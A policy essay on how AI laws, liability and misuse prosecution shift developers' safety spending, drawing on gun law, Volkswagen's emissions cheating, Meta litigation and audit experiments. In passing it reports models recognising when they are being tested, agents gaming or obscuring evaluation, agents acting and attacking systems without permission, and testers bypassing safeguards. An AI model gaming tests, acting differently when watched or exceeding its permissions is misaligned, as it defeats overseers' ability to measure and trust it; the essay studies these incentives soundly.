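OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. Delaying a product costs a company revenue and gives its rivals time to catch up, so these decisions are better evidence than a list of risks that a company is willing to pay for safety. But Jain's explanation concerned what the model did without permission, so it reveals little about how much OpenAI would spend to stop customers from misusing a model that follows instructions perfectly.

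It is also unclear how much the law contributed to these decisions, because so much else happened at the same time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework. TechSpot noted that Senator Bernie Sanders had recently warned that the Senate would act against companies that did not slow down. In September, according to Siddiqui, OpenAI was also short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. It announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

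OpenAI may also have expected lawsuits. By 30 September it already faced one over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). California did not sue until November, so its suit cannot have caused OpenAI's earlier decisions, although fear of such a suit might have. An embarrassing security failure also gives a company reasons to improve its safeguards under almost any legal system.

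In May 2026, OpenAI published a document explaining how its safety practices matched legal requirements in California and the EU, and said that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law then required. If so, the law did not directly force OpenAI to adopt those practices. A mandate can still be useful in such a case because it limits how far the company can weaken its practices when competition intensifies, but nobody will see that benefit while the company exceeds the minimum.

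Researchers could learn more from laws that apply to some developers and not others. For example, they could compare safety staffing at companies just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, before and after the law took effect. But so few companies are near the threshold that one unusual firm could determine the result. Rules on everyday products would give researchers a larger sample. If one state required consent checks for voice cloning, they could compare how much services spent on safety for users in that state and elsewhere, much as Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices.

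### The American shield for gun makers

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) of 2005 blocks most American lawsuits against gun makers over gun crimes, while leaving criminals open to prosecution. It allows some claims over defective designs. But if someone fires the gun in a deliberate criminal act, the law treats that act as the sole legal cause of the injury, which defeats most design claims by crime victims. Liability therefore gives manufacturers little reason to design a gun that a thief cannot fire.

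An episode from before the act suggests that the threat of liability can increase spending on safety. In March 2000, when many American cities were suing the gun industry, Smith & Wesson promised the Clinton administration that it would supply locks with its guns and spend 2% of its firearms revenue on developing "smart guns", which only an authorised person can fire. In return, the federal government and some of the cities agreed not to pursue the company in court.

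The threat of lawsuits had persuaded the company to promise a specific amount of safety research, but gun owners responded with a boycott, and its British parent sold it the next year for a small fraction of what it had paid. A rule that bound every manufacturer would have left the boycotters with fewer alternatives. An AI developer whose customers disliked safeguards could face a similar backlash.

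Progress on smart guns has been slow since PLCAA passed. The large manufacturers have not made them a standard product. In 2023 a start-up, Biofire, began taking orders for a handgun that unlocks when it recognises its owner's fingerprint or face. One would expect this slow progress if PLCAA's liability shield had removed a reason to invest. But the technology was also unreliable for many years, and many gun owners feared it would fail in an emergency.

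A mandate may also have held back smart guns. New Jersey passed a law in 2002 that would have required nearly all new handguns sold in the state to be smart guns, starting three years after the first one became available. This gave opponents of the law a reason to keep any smart gun off the market anywhere in the country. In 2014, dealers in California and Maryland who planned to sell one backed down after furious protests. In 2019, New Jersey replaced the requirement with a milder one that would make dealers stock at least one approved model.

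The incentive that PLCAA removed was not a strong one, since gun makers had already won most of the lawsuits against them and may have expected to pay little even without the act. Congress has also barred the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the agency that oversees most household products, from regulating guns. The industry therefore faces little liability for crime and has no federal regulator for design, and it is hard to tell which matters more. PLCAA also protected every American gun maker at once, which left no unprotected group to compare them with.

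Accident statistics do not settle the question. Accidental gun deaths in the United States fell from 1,521 in 1993 to 789 in 2005 and 486 in 2019, so the decline began long before PLCAA and continued afterwards. These deaths are also a poor test of a law that mainly concerns crime. PLCAA did include a small product mandate, which requires dealers to supply a lock or other secure storage device with most handguns they sell to the public. These devices cost little, and they only protect people if owners use them.

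The shield has not removed every legal incentive. In 2022, insurers for the gun maker Remington agreed to pay $73 million to families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School. The families had relied on the act's exception for unlawful marketing. A settlement like this gives manufacturers a reason to spend more on reviewing their advertisements, but little reason to spend more on design.

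A similar liability shield for AI developers could reduce safety work more than PLCAA did. A gun maker can do little after a sale, but the operator of a hosted AI service can keep improving its safeguards, and a shield would remove a financial reason to do so. Developers of open-weight models are more like gun makers because they have to make most of their safety decisions before releasing a model.

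## How each approach changes the kind of safety work developers do

A company can spend more on safety and end up with a less safe product if the extra money goes to the wrong work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, this happened because a weak rule left one company to do all the safety work. The same problem can also arise within a single company.

Suppose a developer has eight safety engineers. Four improve its filters against requests like those in an official test, and four watch accounts for new kinds of abuse that no test covers. Suppose also that *n* engineers on either job prevent $1 million × √*n* of harm a year, so each group prevents $2 million. The government then requires a test score that takes nine engineers to reach, so the company hires one more engineer and puts all nine on the test. Its wage bill rises by an eighth, but it prevents $3 million of harm a year instead of $4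 million.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. If an employer rewards only the results it can measure, employees neglect the results it can't, and a weaker reward for the measured results can work better. A developer under a product mandate is in much the same position. Developer liability and misuse enforcement reward different kinds of work, so developers under those approaches neglect different tasks.

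### Passing the test

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche sold about 590,000 diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a page by the US environmental regulator, the EPA. The cars passed their tests, but in normal driving they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software recognised a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. This worked because the official procedure was always the same.

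Volkswagen committed fraud and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, but an AI developer can neglect safety without deceiving anyone if it trains its model to refuse only the requests in a test. A model may also learn to recognise tests without any engineer intending it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs sometimes included remarks that someone seemed to be testing it.

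*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI agents can respond to evaluation, and the distinction is useful for companies too. An agent may shift effort towards whatever the evaluator checks, in which case a broader test helps. A more capable agent might instead make its work harder to evaluate, perhaps faster than anyone can improve the tests. The developer with nine engineers only moved its staff, so adding account monitoring to the test would solve the problem. Volkswagen hid its cars' real emissions, so a stricter limit in the same laboratory test would have achieved little.

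There is less evidence that AI developers neglect safety to pass tests. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) asserts that developers optimise systems to pass a benchmark once it becomes a compliance target, but it gives only examples, not measurements. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a developer could report better safety scores just by training a more capable model. The large gap between models' results on old and new over-refusal tests might also reflect training on familiar questions, though researchers designed the newer test to be harder.

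Companies can also try to avoid a test altogether. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers could exploit disputes over how to count training compute to keep their models just below a legal threshold. Regulators might respond by auditing training runs, which would take up both sides' time "without any commensurate gain in actual safety or security".

Supporters of mandates can reply that regulators learn too. A clean-air group uncovered Volkswagen's cheating, according to a Bloomberg headline listed by the Society of Environmental Journalists (2015), after paying for tests on ordinary roads. A week after accusing the company, the EPA announced that it would screen for software like Volkswagen's. An AI regulator could likewise change its questions for every test, keep them secret and examine how the product behaves in ordinary use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* also proposes a separate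 minimum for each aspect of safety, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another. These measures would make cheating harder, but developers could not be sure of passing a secret test, and the government would have to employ people who can keep writing new ones.

### Safety plans and risk reports

A law that requires a safety plan gives companies no fixed test to train for, but they can still comply without becoming safer by promising little or by breaking promises that outsiders cannot check.

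*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median framework scored about 18%, while a company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54%. The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, but most developers could have promised much more, because every practice behind the 54% was already in some company's framework.

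These grades measure promises, and much less is known about whether companies keep them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes outside checks on compliance as limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard audit exists. An earlier update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), cites a study in which companies kept their voluntary commitments best on measures such as watermarking and worst on protecting model weights from theft. This could be because companies favour work that outsiders can see, such as watermarking. But protecting weights is also difficult, and a company may have good security that it doesn't describe in public.

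Social media companies have more experience writing risk reports, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them. Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute compared Meta's and TikTok's reports with internal documents that emerged from American lawsuits and found a consistent gap between the companies' public safety claims and their own data, according to the institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm*. Often fewer than 2% of young users adopted safety tools such as screen-time limits and reminders to take a break. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not switch on its optional break feature.

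A company can list an optional tool in its risk report even if the tool protects almost nobody. Legislators can prevent this by requiring the tool to be on by default, or by making companies report how many people use each safeguard. The comparison also suggests that if companies must write risk reports, someone with access to their internal data needs to check them. In this case, the data came from lawsuits.

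### What lawsuits do to internal research

Before an American civil trial, each side must give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. An engineer's memo describing a danger can help prove that the company foresaw it, and may lead to punitive damages if the company sold the product anyway. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts have long accepted internal safety reports as evidence of what a manufacturer knew. In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages against Ford over a car whose fuel system had proved weak in the company's own crash tests.

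Lawyers therefore have reason to advise silence. VandeHei and Allen call candour "good for safety but terrible for litigation". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes a legal guide's warning about an engineer who creates evidence against his employer by emailing his supervisor about a design flaw. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a guide for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell".

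The most direct evidence that lawsuits change internal research concerns Meta's social networks. In an October 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court examined four sets of messages between Meta researchers. She found that, when Meta already faced related lawsuits, its lawyers had advised the researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" research about teenagers to reduce the company's potential liability. Two of the documents concerned findings that Meta knew its teenage users were developmentally vulnerable.

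Williams ruled that Meta could not keep the messages confidential, because there was probable cause to believe it had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability. She did not decide whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. However, a federal judge in California refused to apply the same crime-fraud exception to certain Meta research documents, according to Field (2026), *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. In July 2026 the District's appeals court let Williams's order stand, holding only that it was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

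A trial in August produced a similar example. Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data* reports that Instagram's lawyers removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety to minimise the chief executive's "litigation exposure risk". He told the jury he hadn't known. If so, he was making decisions about young users without data his own staff had collected.

Companies that suffer cyberattacks behave in much the same way. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They found that lawyers often tell the investigators not to recommend improvements, and increasingly tell them not to write a final report. This makes it harder for the company to learn from the attack and for insurers to learn which defences work. The interviews explain how a company could spend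 heavily after an accident and learn little, but they cannot establish how many later attacks resulted. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) sees no reason to think that AI will be different.

AI developers now have similar reasons for caution. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, whistleblowers' accounts, and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. A lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should admit less and stop making pledges.

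No study has measured whether AI developers do less safety research, or write about it less frankly, because they fear lawsuits. The public record is mixed. OpenAI disclosed little in response to California's subpoenas, according to the state's attorney general, but it had let outside investigators publish a critical report on the break-in.

### When not knowing is negligent

A company that avoids learning about a danger also takes a legal risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. *Operational Agency* argues that an AI developer that ignores its own safety logs and risk assessments is in a weaker position than those owners.

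How a company responds to the threat of liability depends on how courts treat companies that never tested for flaws. Suppose a study costs $100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw that would do $6 million of harm and cost $3 million to fix. A company that does the study expects to spend $700,000, including the chance of having to pay for the fix. If courts would make a company that didn't know about the flaw pay only $1 million when it does harm, skipping the study costs an average of $200,000, so the company skips it. If courts treat the failure to test as negligent and award $5 million, skipping the study costs an average of $1 million, so the company does the study and fixes any flaw it finds.

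Good records can also help a defendant. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation and other industries to argue that thorough safety documentation reduces responsible developers' liability. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy argues that companies deploying autonomous systems should document their risk controls, because jurors may regard even unexpected behaviour as foreseeable. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to tell juries that they spoke openly about dangers and worked hard to reduce them.

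Meta's experience should make lawyers hesitate before cutting research, because the cuts became evidence at trial. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports a $25 billion privacy penalty, which legal experts expect an appeal to reduce, and a $17 billion settlement over teenagers' mental health. But both came years after the conduct, so a manager who will have left by then may still prefer to put little in writing.

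Under negligence law, a company benefits most from records that show reasonable care, so its staff may spend time documenting precautions instead of improving them. Strict liability would reduce this incentive, because the company would have to pay even if its records showed reasonable care. Companies would still have an incentive to avoid writing down dangerous findings that could expose them to punitive damages.

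### What prosecutors need from developers

Prosecuting people who misuse a model doesn't require its developer to change it, but the developer's records can help the police identify offenders. A government that relied on prosecution would therefore reward logging, identity checks and cooperation more than training models to refuse harmful requests. A company whose model wrote a fraudster's script can help secure a conviction if it kept records, but a refusal may prevent the fraud and leave no case to prosecute.

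The numbers a company can publish have the same bias, because it can count banned accounts and reports to the police but not the frauds that people gave up on after a refusal. Based on these incentives, developers in places with more prosecutions would be expected to do less work on refusals, but nobody has tested this prediction.

Developer liability can discourage companies from keeping the records that prosecutors need. In a lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence will be harder for a company that monitors its users closely. Its logs may also help people suing it for unrelated reasons, such as the newspapers in OpenAI's copyright case. The newspapers later accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversations, according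 to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These conflicts strengthen the case for legally requiring companies to keep certain records.

The main advantage of not regulating developers is that their researchers can work on questions no regulator has thought to ask. Compliance tests would be hard to write for research into why models flatter their users or how a model represents a false statement internally. Managers staffing a large compliance programme may cut such projects first. But a developer without legal duties can cut them too, so the advantage matters mainly at companies that already want to do the research.

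### Preventing misuse or making models reliable

Preventing misuse and making a model reliable and honest are different jobs. A model could refuse to help with any fraud and still invent medical advice, or it could follow instructions perfectly and so help people commit fraud. Some work serves both purposes, such as monitoring that detects an agent breaking into a computer whether or not a customer told it to. But a filter for sexual images doesn't make a model more honest, and the team building it is not available for other work.

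Rules differ in which job they make more urgent. The directions in this table are inferences from what each rule penalises.

| Rule | Where a developer would probably move staff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Misuse | The ban concerns images that users request |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Both | The risks include cyberattacks and loss of control |
| Liability for foreseeable misuse | Misuse | The company pays for its customers' crimes |
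| White House third-party clause | Model behaviour | States could not penalise developers for users' crimes, but could still act on other failures |
| Rhode Island's SB 358 | Model behaviour | The developer pays for wrongful behaviour that no user intended or could have foreseen |
| Prosecution of misusers alone | Logging and investigations | Police need evidence |

The White House's clause might therefore help reliability somewhat but weaken work against misuse. Tran warns that putting such a boundary into law could affect what developers "understand to be their responsibility". The October suits against OpenAI encourage work on reliability and honesty, because the plaintiffs complain of dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions and models that flatter users to keep them engaged.

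No study has measured whether any of these rules moved staff from one job to the other. The nearest evidence is about published research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the big AI companies concentrate on theoretical risks and neglect the harms their products already cause. It says that documented abuse by users has not led to proportionate research on safeguards after release. If that is right, light regulation has not produced much public research on misuse. But publications are a poor guide to staffing, because a team that tracks down fraudsters has good reason not to publish its methods.

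### Outside testers and whistleblowers

Outsiders can find problems that a company has missed or would rather not record, but testing a safeguard looks like misuse. Someone who checks whether Grok will undress a person in a photograph sends the same request as someone who wants the picture. The company may ban the tester's account, and a tester who gets around a safeguard may worry about hacking laws. Strict misuse enforcement without exceptions for testing could therefore drive away people who make products safer.

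Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed a safe harbour for these testers, under which companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* suggests that governments could at least make developers disclose whether they have such a policy. A company's promise cannot bind a prosecutor, so testers also need protection in the criminal law. A legislature could stop misusers from claiming this protection afterwards by limiting it to people whose tests involve no real victims, who promptly report what they find to the company and who wait a fixed time before publishing.

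Whistleblower protection counters the silence that lawsuits encourage, because researchers still know what a report contained before a lawyer shortened it. The states relied on whistleblowers in their suits against OpenAI, which suggests that whistleblowers can be important even when a company publishes a good deal about its own failures. Laws such as SB 53 already protect some employees who raise concerns, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* proposes adding incentives for those who report violations.

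Protecting employees who disclose research has limits, because they cannot reveal the results of a study the company never ran. A leak may also make managers more secretive. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst opposed publishing the company's user research after seeing it "misinterpreted and misrepresented" in a famous leak.

### Incident reports and audits

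Companies would report more accidents if reporting did them less harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that developers report incidents anonymously to a government database, which would publish trends and advice. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI, where an incident at one of a handful of large developers may be easy to recognise.

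Schwarcz and colleagues suggest a compromise for cyberattacks that seems better suited to serious AI incidents. Investigators' analysis and recommendations would stay confidential whether or not a lawyer was involved, but the company would have to disclose specified evidence about what happened. Engineers could then write frankly about how to fix the problem, while victims and regulators would still get the facts. Much would depend on which evidence was specified, since a company could put anything else in the confidential part.

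Independent audits address the weakness of safety plans most directly, because an auditor can check whether a company does what it promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for rigorous outside assessment of the leading developers, and Illinois already requires annual audits. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may choose a lenient one.

Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire pollution auditors. Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI audits would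 probably improve by less, because judging a safety programme is much harder than measuring pollution, but the reforms are cheap enough to copy anyway.

A legislature should be careful about what it gives a company for passing certification. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* opposes blanket immunity in exchange for it, which would turn the certificate into one more test to pass. Auditors also need to see a company's internal data, not only the documents it prepares for them. Without lawsuits, for example, nobody outside Meta would have known that it expected 99% of teenagers to leave its break feature switched off.
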